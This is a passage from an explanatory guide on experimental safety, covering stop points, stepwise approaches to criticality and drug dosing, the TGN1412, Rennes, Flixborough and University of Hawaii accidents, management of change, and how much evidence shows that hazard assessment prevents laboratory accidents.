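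Suppose a reaction runs at 20 °C and could heat the mixture by 50 °C without cooling. If all the reagent is in the flask and none has reacted when the cooling fails, the mixture could reach 70 °C. Suppose calorimetry also shows that, during a slow addition, no more than a fifth of the reagent is ever in the flask unreacted. If the pump stops when the cooling fails, the temperature can rise by only about 10 °C, to 30 °C.

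If decomposition becomes detectable at 60 °C, the first plan could set off a second reaction that releases more heat, while the slow addition leaves a margin of 30 °C. That margin depends on the pump stopping, which is a good reason to connect the pump to a temperature sensor. Slow decomposition may also begin below 60 °C, and a large vessel may trap heat too slight for the instrument to detect.

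At each step, the team should predict the temperature and compare it with the measurement. If the team predicts that a batch ten times larger will run 7 °C warmer than its bath, and it runs 11 °C warmer, the liquid may still be cool enough to be safe, but the team has no sound basis for choosing a larger amount because its prediction was wrong.

### How to write a stop point

A stop point needs enough detail for a tired student to follow it without interpreting it. For the tenfold batch, the team might write:

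| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Temperature of the liquid minus that of the bath, read continuously |
| Threshold | 10 °C |
| Who halts the work | Anyone present, without asking; a controller also stops the pump automatically |
| Work under way | Stop adding reagent, keep stirring and cooling, close the hood; leave if the liquid reaches 45 °C |
| Who may restart it | The PI and a chemist from another group, in writing |
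| Condition for restarting | They can explain the extra heat and have recalculated the next step |

The threshold must leave time to act. If the liquid can warm by 3 °C a minute and people need two minutes to notice and respond, it can warm by 6 °C before they act. The threshold must therefore be at least 6 °C below the dangerous temperature, and preferably lower, because a runaway reaction speeds up as it heats.

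More people should be able to halt the work than to restart it, because an unjustified restart may injure someone, which is worse than the afternoon an unnecessary halt may waste.

When teams set stop points, they can easily forget to plan for work already under way. Switching everything off may be the wrong response, because a reagent can build up in an unstirred flask. In a drug trial, people who have already taken the drug still need care after dosing stops.

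Drug trials have the most detailed rules of this kind. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) calls for unambiguous rules that stop dosing immediately and specify whether the halt is temporary or final. Researchers may restart without fresh approval only if their review meets conditions they wrote beforehand. They may also be allowed to take longer to review results between doses, but they always need approval to take less time. A laboratory could apply the same principle by letting anyone lower a threshold during a run but no one raise it.

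*Dietary supplementation with Bifidobacterium longum subsp. infantis*, the protocol for a trial of a probiotic in breastfed babies, requires researchers to stop increasing the dose if any of three treated babies has an adverse event, such as a fever above 38.9 °C. They then give the same dose to three more babies and a placebo to two. If none has an adverse event, the researchers resume the increases; otherwise, they go back to the previous dose.

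Repeating the dose helps distinguish a reaction from an ordinary childhood fever, but it exposes more babies to a dose that may have caused harm. The European Medicines Agency does not accept such repeats in early trials of new medicines once a dose has met the criteria for stopping further increases. Its approach is also safer for a new material, so a chemist who reaches a stop point should use a smaller amount to find the cause before trying the same batch size again.

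### Why the threshold has to come first

A team loses nothing by choosing a cautious limit before a run. Once work has started, stopping may mean losing a batch or missing a deadline, and going a little further looks like a small change from what people have already done. Early warning signs are also usually ambiguous. A written threshold lets a junior researcher stop the work without having to convince anyone that the danger is real.

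A 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France, shows what can happen after an ambiguous warning. The company Biotrial was giving healthy volunteers repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller. *French drug trial had three major failings, says initial report* (Hawkes, 2016) recounts that one man went to hospital on the evening of 10 January and that dosing continued after he fell ill. He later died. The French medicines agency's report, *examen des données cliniques et d’imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains* (ANSM), records that six volunteers in the 50 mg group went to hospital and that experts clearly linked five of the cases to the drug.

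The French social affairs inspectorate criticised Biotrial for continuing to dose the group, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016). The inspectorate also found that the companies had not introduced closer monitoring and did not tell the authorities until 14 January.

This case suggests that it is safer for a rule to require a pause after any unexpected hospital admission, so that the cause can be worked out during the pause. The European guideline now recommends halting if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that is "at least possibly" related to the drug, but someone who believes the illness is a coincidence could still continue under that rule. We can't tell from one case how often people carry on after a warning, and a hospital admission is harder to interpret than a temperature reading.

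### Approaching a nuclear chain reaction in steps

Nuclear physicists have used a stepwise method since the first reactor. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The value *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. If *k* is below 1, each chain reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself, and the material is critical.

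Below that point, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons, which adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). This total, called the multiplication, M, is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. M grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, so a graph of M has no clear end point. Physicists instead plot 1/M, which falls to zero when the material becomes critical.

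Calculating M exactly requires the strength of the neutron source, which is usually unknown. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) therefore uses the starting count rate divided by the current count rate. If the rate has doubled, the result is 0.5.

Enrico Fermi established the method while building CP-1, the first reactor. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), his team placed indium foils in the centre of the growing pile and measured how radioactive the neutrons made them. They corrected the readings for the pile's changing shape and plotted the inverse against the number of uranium layers. The graph showed clearly at which layer the pile would become critical.

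*Procedure for Critical Experiment* describes a version of this method for a uranium solution. The uranium comes in separate bottles with known contents, and the team extends the graph again after adding uranium to improve its estimate of the critical mass. The team also adds water to keep the ratio of hydrogen to uranium almost constant. Hydrogen slows neutrons and so changes the critical mass, so points measured at different ratios would not form a reliable trend.

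These invented figures show why one prediction is not enough:

| Uranium-235 added | Counts per second | 1/M | Critical mass predicted from the last two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 100 | 1.00 | None |
| 200 g | 125 | 0.80 | 1,000 g |
| 400 g | 182 | 0.55 | 840 g |
| 550 g | 303 | 0.33 | 775 g |
| 650 g | 588 | 0.17 | 756 g |

A team that trusted the first prediction and went straight to 900 g would have expected to stay 10 percent below the critical mass, but would have gone well past it. One simple precaution is never to add more than half the difference between the current mass and the latest predicted critical mass. Every step in the table after the first follows this rule. There is no earlier trend to base the first step on, so the team has to calculate its size and keep it small.

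The method works because the count rate follows the hazard closely and theory predicts where the graph will end. It does not prevent a physical slip. In August 1945, the Los Alamos physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks around a plutonium core when his counters showed that the next brick would take the core past critical. As he pulled the brick back, he dropped it onto the core, and the radiation killed him. Nine months later, his colleague Louis Slotin was lowering half of a neutron-reflecting shell over plutonium by hand when it slipped, and the radiation killed him too.

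Both had also worked on the Dragon machine, which was built to make uranium briefly supercritical by passing a uranium slug through a uranium ring. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that the slug twice heated up, expanded and stuck in the ring. One burst was larger than expected and exposed staff to radiation, but caused no long-term effects.

Distance and shielding protect people when a prediction is wrong or someone makes a mistake. At Oak Ridge in January 1968, a uranium solution unexpectedly became critical during a routine series of experiments. According to *Criticality Accidents*, the solution was in a well-shielded area and the radiation alarm worked. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *'Criticality' Experiments Enhance Nuclear Safety, Security, and Effectiveness* describes a more recent plutonium experiment, which the team watched from a control room after five years of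 preparation.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) covers 60 accidents worldwide. According to Boing Boing's *Tickling the Dragon* (2009), 38 of these happened in research reactors or during experiments, including experiments to find the critical point. These accidents show that a stepwise method needs other safeguards as well, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without the number of experiments that went well.

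### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, a company in London gave TGN1412 to people for the first time. The drug was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, which help control the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug and two others, also healthy, received a placebo. The dose was 500 times lower than one that had caused no harm in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose human doses.

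The researchers did plan to raise the dose in steps, waiting 14 days before giving a second group five times the dose. But within the first group, they started a new infusion every 10 minutes. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who treated the men, reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. The first man's headache could therefore have begun at 08:50 at the earliest, when four men had already received the drug and the fifth infusion was due. All six men's immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and within 16 hours the men were critically ill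 with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

If the researchers had waited a day after dosing the first man, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason to treat people simultaneously in such trials apart from speed, cost, convenience and more consistent data. It suggested treating people in pairs, one with the drug and one with a placebo, and waiting between pairs. Six pairs would need five waits, so waiting a day each time would have added less than a week to a trial that already planned two weeks between groups.

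The Society also found that the planners had foreseen this kind of reaction but thought the risk was low. Neither the medical assessor at the UK regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the intervals. The trial measured the right signals too late to use them. In monkeys, two of these signals peaked about two hours after the dose, but the plan was to sample the men's blood after one and four hours. A laboratory elsewhere analysed the samples, so the staff did not have the results as the men became ill.

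### The rules that followed

Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that a UK expert group quickly advised giving the first dose in similar trials to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline in 2007 and revised it after the Rennes death. The revision came into force in February 2018.

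The guideline covers three decisions. The first is the starting dose, which for healthy volunteers should normally be below the dose expected to have a drug effect. Researchers can work from the highest dose that caused no harm in animals or from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. They then usually reduce the result to allow for a new type of drug, lasting effects or doubts about the animal tests. *Beyond Body Weight* describes the second method as mandatory for high-risk biological drugs, but the guideline allows either method if the choice is scientifically justified.

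The plan must set a maximum size for each increase and a limit on total exposure. Increases should be smaller where a slightly higher dose could have a much larger effect. Researchers must compare the exposure limit with the highest exposure of any one person, because an average could hide the danger to that person.

Under the same guideline, one person in each group should receive the drug first, either alone or alongside someone who receives a placebo. Researchers should then review the results before treating anyone else. For healthy volunteers, the rules must halt dosing after one serious reaction, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group.

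These thresholds can be reached before there is statistical proof of harm. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men on the drug became ill and neither man on the placebo did. Using a common statistical test, the Royal Statistical Society calculated that this pattern would have a 3.6 percent probability if the drug had no effect, only slightly below the usual 5 percent cut-off. Waiting for that result would have meant injuring all six men.

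Waiting times differ among recent trials. In *A phase 1 trial of lipid-encapsulated mRNA encoding a monoclonal antibody*, researchers treated the first three people in each group at least seven days apart, then the remaining five. In the *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study*, which tests melatonin in newborns with brain injuries, the team watches the first baby at each dose for 100 hours after the last treatment. No other baby can join until a safety board has reviewed the results.

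Even with these waits, a drug that harms one person in five has a 51 percent chance of leaving the first three unharmed.

### When stop points fail

A stop point works only if a warning sign appears before the harm. A friction-sensitive explosive may detonate under a spatula without warming up first, so a thermometer gives no warning. For such a compound, the team has to rely on a small quantity, shielding and tools that keep hands away from it.

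Harm may also appear after the team has gone on to the next step. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* discusses a cancer trial in which patients can receive a radioactive drug every six weeks, but only side effects in the first six weeks count when researchers choose the next dose. If a side effect takes ten weeks to appear, other patients may already be receiving a higher dose. To address this, the European Medicines Agency asks researchers to review all earlier groups before each increase. This review can catch a reaction that appears a week late, but not a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, so a team working with a possible carcinogen has to rely on containment instead.

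Some measurements do not reveal the hazard at all. The monkeys given TGN1412 stayed well partly because the drug's target is distributed differently on their immune cells. Tests on human blood after the accident also failed to reproduce the reaction, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that researchers reproduced it only when they fixed the antibody to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it. The antiviral drug fialuridine killed five people in a 1993 trial after tests in several animal species had given no warning. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the difference to a transport protein that only humans have in the relevant part of the cell.

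A team can check whether a measurement would reveal a hazard by working out what the instrument would read if the hazard were present. For example, the reading from a thermometer in the cooling bath might barely change while the liquid in the flask overheats. If nobody can name a reading that would change before someone got hurt, a good result is little evidence that the next step is safe.

Raising the amount gradually doesn't help if the first amount is already too large. In the TGN1412 drug trial, researchers had planned four dose levels, and the lowest nearly killed six people. When a team can't justify its starting amount with evidence about the hazard itself, it should start with the smallest amount it can measure reliably.

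## Reassessing when the experiment changes

A team that scales up in steps is soon running a different experiment from the one it assessed. A new solvent, a borrowed pump or a new student can also change the experiment. The process industries handle this with management of change, which requires someone to check a planned change against the existing hazard assessment before it goes ahead.

### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

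The best-known example of why this rule matters is the explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. The works made a raw material for nylon by reacting air with cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six reactors at 155 °C. According to the official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), cyclohexane began leaking from the fifth reactor on 27 March. The next morning, managers found a crack about six feet long and decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe. They saw this as a routine plumbing job, and the plant was running again by 1 April.

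The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Engineers calculated that a straight pipe of that size could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so the pipe had two bends. It hung between two bellows, flexible joints that were not designed for sideways forces. The pressure inside produced a thrust of about 38 tonnes, and nobody calculated what this would do to a bent pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which would have shown that the design was unsafe.

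Staff tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, although the plant's safety valve opened only at 11. The inquiry thought that a proper strength test would almost certainly have broken the pipe and so prevented the disaster. The pipe held for two months before it ruptured. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture, but the inquiry examined this theory at length and rejected it.

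The bypass also made an old habit more dangerous. During start-up, at least one technician let the pressure climb to about 9.2 before venting it. The original plant could easily withstand this, but the same habit could now take the bypass above its highest test pressure.

Staffing had changed too. The works engineer had left early in the year, and nobody still on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with a complex engineering problem. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the chemical engineer Richard Mundy describes an earlier change that nobody had assessed. Staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the reactor, and nitrates in the treated water cracked the steel. Mundy thinks a review might still have missed this, because it might have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion.

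### From proposal to approval

The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. In the US, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 rule, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before each change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

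Under the process that Mundy describes, combined with the US rule, the Flixborough bypass would have gone through five stages:

1. Proposal: an engineer explains the problem, compares possible solutions and submits drawings and calculations. A proper drawing would have shown the difference in height.
2. Risk assessment: people who did not propose the change examine the finished design, using HazOp if it is complex. One Flixborough engineer had sketched proper supports for the pipe, but nobody installed them. Here they would become an action for someone to complete.
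3. Approval: a manager senior enough for the remaining risk accepts or rejects the change, and sets an end date if it is temporary.
4. Preparation: staff update the instructions, train the operators and confirm that the equipment matches the design before any dangerous chemical goes in.
5. Close-out: staff remove a temporary change on time or send it for another review. For a permanent one, they finish updating the plant's documents.

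Some companies also have a shorter route for urgent changes, with a full assessment as soon as possible afterwards. This is safe only if someone competent to judge the change is on duty. The Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* (2001) advises companies to also review departures from normal operation, such as an unusual start-up.

The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind" from review, defining it as one that "satisfies the design specification". A plant can therefore replace a worn valve with another of the same type. Without this exemption, important requests would be hard to spot among those for trivial repairs. But the exemption can let a hazardous change through if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a pressure gauge gives its range and fitting but omits the need to avoid sparks, an electronic gauge could count as a replacement in kind for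 a mechanical one.

### Adapting the rule to research

Few research laboratories hold enough material for the US rule to apply, since the threshold for most flammable liquids is 10,000 pounds. A laboratory that adopted the full procedure voluntarily would soon struggle, because researchers change something in nearly every run. If eight researchers each changed two things a day, they would generate 80 requests in a five-day week. Mundy warns that people may try to bypass a slow process, and researchers would have more reason to do so than plant operators. Much laboratory apparatus also has no design specification, so nobody can tell whether a replacement is like for like.

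The American Chemical Society therefore asks researchers to learn which changes are likely to matter. Its guide gives 16 examples, including:

- a different solvent, or a starting material with an extra reactive group;
- an older or more concentrated material, or one with a trace contaminant;
- a larger scale;
- new equipment, or equipment used in a way the manufacturer did not intend;
- a new team member, or the loss of an experienced one;
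- a new location, or a change in humidity or temperature;
- a new kind of waste;
- stress or fatigue.

This list is a useful reminder, but it covers too much for a group to send every item for approval. The group can instead apply the society's thresholds, each with a named approver, to changes as well as new experiments. Regulations set some thresholds, such as those for a new X-ray source, and the laboratory sets others from its own expertise. Below a threshold, researchers still compare the change with the existing assessment, but they can do so themselves.

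The society also wants revisions to be easy. A dated line in the laboratory notebook recording what changed and why the assessment still holds takes a minute to write. If every revision required a new form and three signatures, the written assessment would probably fall out of date.

People need to know why each control is there. Someone who knows only that the procedure calls for a particular pump may replace it with one that lacks the feature that made the original safe. Writing the reason beside each control helps prevent this mistake.

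The society recommends periodic reviews but does not say how often. The US process-safety rule requires plants to update their hazard analyses at least every five years, but many research projects don't last that long. A laboratory could instead review its assessments every six months and whenever someone joins or leaves. The society says organisations have found its strategies effective, but it gives no figures.

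### Gradual drift

Periodic reviews matter because small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a student increases a batch by a quarter each week. Each increase looks modest, and the previous run went well. After ten increases, the batch is more than nine times the size the group assessed.

The remedy is to compare each proposal with the version the group assessed, however many runs have succeeded since. The student can write the assessed quantity, concentration and temperature at the top of each notebook page and measure every change from those values until a new assessment replaces them.

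Drift is harder to notice when it doesn't involve a measurable quantity. People may stop closing the hood fully or start leaving a reaction unattended, and each uneventful run makes this seem more normal. This is another reason to invite researchers from other groups to observe.

### The University of Hawaii explosion

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. The university commissioned an independent investigation by the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, which produced the *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016). The researcher's laboratory grew bacteria that use these gases and carbon dioxide to make material for bioplastics. Since 2013, it had run bioreactors in which the gases flowed from separate cylinders and mixed only briefly on their way to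 the bacteria.

The researcher joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that wasted less gas. That month, in notes for a meeting with the PI, she asked whether they needed to keep oxygen below an explosion limit mentioned in several papers, and whether mixtures above it that were safe on a small scale would be "safe to scale up". She also asked whether she should write a risk assessment. The investigators found no answers to her questions, and she raised no more safety concerns in her later notes.

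The PI's original plan kept the oxygen in a separate line. The team later decided to store all three gases together in a 50-litre tank, large enough to supply the culture for three days. The laboratory already mixed the same gases for small cultures, but in a 3.8-litre vessel. By the last fill, the tank held roughly 30 times as much gas as the small vessel did at the top of its usual pressure range.

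The investigators found no documented risk analysis for using the tank with hydrogen and oxygen. The team had considered parts of the problem:

| Change | What the team considered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the gases together | A steady supply for the bacteria | The tank would hold a large amount of explosive gas |
| Using a 50-litre tank | Leaks and the maximum pressure | The manufacturer intended it only for dry air and warned against flammable gases |
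| Fitting digital gauges | More accurate readings | The gauges were not certified for use with flammable gas |
| Raising the pressure | The tank's limit of 140 pounds per square inch (psi) | An explosion would be far more powerful than the limit allowed for |

The researcher filled the tank 11 times in just over six weeks. The first fill reached 37 psi, one in early March reached 99, and the last reached 117. The pressure sometimes fell between fills, but the overall rise looks like drift. The PI and the researcher reviewed the experiments every week and were reassured that the pressure stayed below the 140 psi limit.

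That limit applied to gas that stayed unburned. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety estimates that an explosion can raise the pressure to as much as 20 times its starting value. An explosion of the first fill could therefore have reached about 740 psi, and the tank's design standard required it to withstand only about 500, so the tank could have burst on its first day of use. The rising pressure made the danger worse, but the more important change was the decision to store the mixture in the tank at all, which a limit on weekly increases would not have caught.

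Other people had seen the tank without recognising the danger. A technician replaced its cracked seals, assuming it was for air, and later said he would have refused if he had known about the hydrogen. Telling him what would go into the tank might have been enough to stop the project. A safety inspector visited in January 2016, when the tank was already there, but used a checklist that mainly covered storage, fume hoods and training records.

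There were two clear warnings before the explosion. Weeks earlier, the researcher told the PI that she had got electric shocks when she touched the tank and the small vessel, neither of which was grounded. On 15 March, she pressed the button on the small vessel's digital gauge, heard a crack, and found singed and broken culture dishes inside. The PI strongly advised her not to use that vessel again, but nobody stopped work with the tank, which contained the same gases and had the same model of gauge. The next day, she pressed the button on the tank's gauge and the tank exploded. The investigators think that static electricity, probably from her body, passed through the gauge and ignited the gas.

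The UC Center for Laboratory Safety recommended that researchers write an amendment before changing the scale, temperature, pressure, equipment or people in a highly hazardous procedure, and that a committee with relevant experts review it. It also recommended that anyone, including an undergraduate, be able to stop such work after a near miss. The university set up a faculty-led committee to review highly hazardous experiments. The proposed amendment process addresses the failures in this case, but the investigators did not test how many dangerous changes it would catch or how much time it would take.

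People can also amend an assessment only if one already exists. The university had no formal system for assessing processes with explosive gases, so if its only rule had been to assess changes, the team would have compared the tank with a small vessel that was itself dangerous.

### Sorting five proposed changes

The invented reaction between compounds A and B, from the chemistry section's worked example, shows how a small group might sort changes to an experiment. The group has assessed a procedure that uses 2 millimoles of each compound in 9 grams of solution at 20 °C. A syringe pump adds B slowly, and the student works in a hood behind a shield. If all the reaction's heat stayed in the liquid, the liquid would warm by about 17 °C.

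The group lets a researcher proceed if a change leaves every answer in the what-if table the same. If a control might work differently but a quick check can show whether it does, the researcher tells the supervisor before proceeding. The group reassesses any change that alters what could happen or how bad it could be, and any batch more than twice the assessed size. The PI and a chemist from another group must approve the new assessment.

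Last week, the supervisor allowed a run with 3 millimoles. The student now proposes five changes:

| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new bottle of the same solvent, from the same supplier and of the same grade | Proceed | It is a like-for-like replacement; the student records the batch number |
| Use a different model of syringe pump | Tell the supervisor | The assessment requires a pump that cannot restart by itself after a power cut |
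| Have another student run it in a different laboratory | Tell the supervisor | The new student needs a practice run, and someone must check the hood and shield |
| Use 5 grams of solution for 2 millimoles | Reassess | The possible temperature rise increases from 17 °C to 30 °C |
| Increase the batch from 3 to 4.5 millimoles at the assessed concentration | Reassess | It is only half as much again as last week's batch, but 2.25 times the assessed amount |

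The fourth change shows why a limit on quantity is not enough, since the student would use no more of either compound. The first decision would not apply to an old, half-empty bottle. Some solvents form explosive peroxides as they age, so that bottle would not count as a like-for-like replacement.

If the student wants to make both of the last two changes, the group should assess them together. With 4.5 millimoles in 5 grams of solution, the mixture could warm by about 67 °C. That would take it past the solvent's boiling point of 66 °C, which neither change would do alone.

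## Whether formal hazard assessment prevents laboratory accidents

People who recommend hazard assessment usually claim that it finds hazards, changes how people work, and reduces injuries as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a team could find every hazard and still run the experiment without changing its plan.

The strongest evidence for formal hazard assessment is that structured methods find many hazards, although the two teams that analysed the warfarin clinic probably missed many too. There is much less evidence that assessment changes what researchers do. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing accident rates in research laboratories that assess their experiments with rates in laboratories that don't.

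### How many researchers assess hazards first

In a Canadian survey by Ayi and Hon, 27 percent of researchers said they never did any kind of risk assessment before laboratory work. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) reports this figure but gives the sample as 56 people in one passage and 85 in another. Even if Ayi and Hon had picked people at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 39 percent with a sample of 56, or from 18 to 36 percent with 85. The data apparently come from Ayi's thesis, *The current state of safety within the wet laboratories*, which covered a single medium-sized university.

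In a survey by Schröder and colleagues, 18 percent of academic researchers reported assessing risk, compared with 36 percent in government and 43 percent in industry. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes this as the use of "risk assessment methods", which could suggest that four in five academics never consider the risk at all.

That reading is probably wrong, because the 18 percent seems to count only formal assessments. Schröder and colleagues seem to have used an international survey of about 2,400 scientists. *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reported its early results in Scientific American in January 2013. About a quarter of the US scientists said they used their organisation's approved form, and more than half said they assessed risk "informally". If 18 percent of academics and about 40 percent of the others used a form, the overall share would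 be roughly a quarter, as the survey found.

Almost two-thirds of the British scientists used an approved form, which the UK's safety regulator requires. A legal duty can evidently get more people to fill in a form. The survey didn't show whether British researchers also had fewer accidents.

All these figures are self-reported. Scientists registered on nature.com received the international survey by e-mail, and research leaders were asked to pass it on, so people who care about safety may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also know which answer makes them look responsible. Ménard and Trant point out that none of the surveys they reviewed corrected for this, and the true rates of assessment may be lower.

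Asking researchers whether they feel safe doesn't help much either. In the international survey, 86 percent considered their laboratory a safe place to work, yet just under half had been injured in some way. A newer survey, *From Survey to Action* (2026), covered 245 laboratory workers at one large US university. Of these, 52 percent described their laboratory's work as moderate or high risk, but 96 percent called the laboratory safe. Those who had taken more safety courses were no more likely to feel safe.

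The same survey found that 85 percent of respondents used SOPs in their laboratories and 68 percent said their laboratories documented near misses. Graduate students were much more likely than staff to report using SOPs (91 versus 69 percent). The survey did not collect injury rates, so it can't show whether the laboratories with these practices had fewer accidents.

### What accident records can show

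When John Trant joined the University of Windsor's chemistry department, he also became co-lead of its safety committee. He looked for training and other measures that studies had shown to reduce accidents but found very little, according to University Affairs' *Paper raises concerns about the lack of research on academic lab safety*. He then reviewed the research with Dana Ménard, a clinical psychologist.

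No organisation appears to have compiled the yearly number of accidents in academic laboratories. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Laboratory Incident Data* lists chemical incidents from January 2001 to July 2018 in places ranging from private research laboratories to middle schools. A contributor to a safety mailing list gave its totals as 260 incidents, 10 deaths and 489 injuries, and called them an underestimate. A list like this can't give an accident rate because it doesn't include the number of people at work or their hours.

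Ménard and Trant found only one study that properly investigated accidents across several institutions. In it, Hellman, Savage and Keefe examined 574 accidents that occurred at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. Four in five happened in teaching laboratories and only 13 percent in research laboratories. Many involved techniques that chemists no longer use, such as pipetting by mouth.

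Many accidents also go unreported. Ménard and Trant cite studies in which 25 to 38 percent of laboratory staff had been involved in an accident or injury that they did not report to their supervisor. A safety programme that reduces injuries can therefore appear to increase them if it also encourages reporting. Suppose a university has 100 injuries a year and people report 60 of them. A new programme cuts the injuries to 80 and persuades people to report 90 percent. The university now records 72 injuries, 20 percent more than before, even though the actual number has fallen by 20 percent.

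An investigation of a single accident can show how a formal assessment might have interrupted the chain of events, but not how often assessments do so. At Texas Tech, for example, nobody had formally assessed the larger batch, but that alone does not show that an assessment would have prevented the explosion. Investigators do not count the unassessed experiments that ended safely. If only 18 percent of academic researchers assess risk formally, about 82 percent of accidents would follow no formal assessment even if assessments had no effect.

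### South Korea's records

South Korea has better records of laboratory accidents than most countries. Its *Act on the Establishment of Safe Laboratory Environment* (2005) makes the science ministry collect accident statistics. A 2014 amendment requires laboratory directors to analyse hazards before research begins and report the results to the head of their institution. The requirement still applies, and Seoul National University (2026) publishes a guide to writing the report.

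*Characteristic Analysis of Laboratory Accidents in Korea* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined institutions covered by the law between 2018 and 2020. Accident rates were higher at institutions that had not carried out routine and regular inspections. Safety training completion rates were also lower at institutions that had accidents than at those that had none.

This is the closest evidence so far to a link between safety procedures and laboratory accidents, but it concerns inspections and training and does not isolate the effect of hazard analysis. An institution that skips inspections may also have older equipment or less interested managers. The institutions that had accidents also had more researchers and laboratories, and larger institutions are more likely to have at least one accident in a year. At Korea's average accident rate in 2019, that chance would be about 2 percent for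 an institution with 100 people and 83 percent for one with 10,000. The institutions that had accidents also spent more on safety, probably because they were larger and did more dangerous work. This link does not show that the spending caused the accidents, and the link with inspections needs similar caution.

The Korean records suggest which accidents an assessment might prevent. In *Analysis of accidents in chemistry/chemical engineering laboratories in Korea*, Kim, Jo and Roh attributed 62 percent of explosions and 52 percent of fires to abnormal or runaway reactions. A what-if analysis or a calorimeter test can reveal that danger beforehand. But the ministry blamed 30 percent of all laboratory accidents in 2019 on people not wearing protective equipment and 16 percent on people breaking safety rules. In many of those cases somebody presumably already knew the precaution, so another assessment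 would have helped only if it had led to a control that didn't depend on people remembering it.

### Where the "10 to 50 times" claim comes from

There is no traceable data behind the claim, repeated in many articles, that academic laboratories have 10 to 50 times as many accidents as industrial ones. Industrial researchers report more formal assessment than academic researchers do. If both statements were reliable, they would at least be consistent with assessment preventing accidents.

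*Improving Laboratory Safety in Schools* (Kaufman, 1989) contains an early version of this claim. James Kaufman, who ran laboratory safety seminars, wrote that "estimates suggest" an injury rate in school and college laboratories 10 to 50 times the norm in the chemical industry, but he did not say whose estimates they were. By 1995, a standard handbook of laboratory safety gave the same range as a comparison with industrial laboratories. That is a different comparison, because most people in the chemical industry don't work in laboratories.

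Safety officers later asked Kaufman about the estimate, and *Source of the OSHA statement* (Backus, 2016), a mailing-list discussion, records their accounts. Bruce Backus, of Washington University in St. Louis, understood that Kaufman had surveyed a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. Ben Owens, of the University of Nevada, recalled Kaufman saying that the estimate did not rest on any single data set. Imke Schroeder wrote that Kaufman had told a UCLA chemist there was no basis for the number beyond his own estimation. R&D World nevertheless makes this personal estimate look like a federal finding by attributing the range to the Chemical Safety Board's report on Texas Tech.

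A more precise version is that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. It comes from a 2013 letter by executives of Dow Chemical, Corning and DuPont, which Lab Manager quoted. The executives called the facts "unequivocal" and attributed them to OSHA statistics. Backus asked the lead author, William Banholzer of Dow, how he had calculated the figure. Banholzer had divided the injury rate for the whole college and university sector by the rate for Dow.

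Neither number in that calculation is a laboratory injury rate. The university number includes cooks, cleaners and maintenance workers, and the other covers one company with an unusually good record. Backus noted that by the same method, laboratories at DuPont and Corning would seem three to five times as dangerous as an "industrial lab". A 2022 paper, *Implementation of Chemical Health, Safety, and Environmental Risk Assessment in Laboratories*, even presented the result of that calculation as the finding of an OSHA survey.

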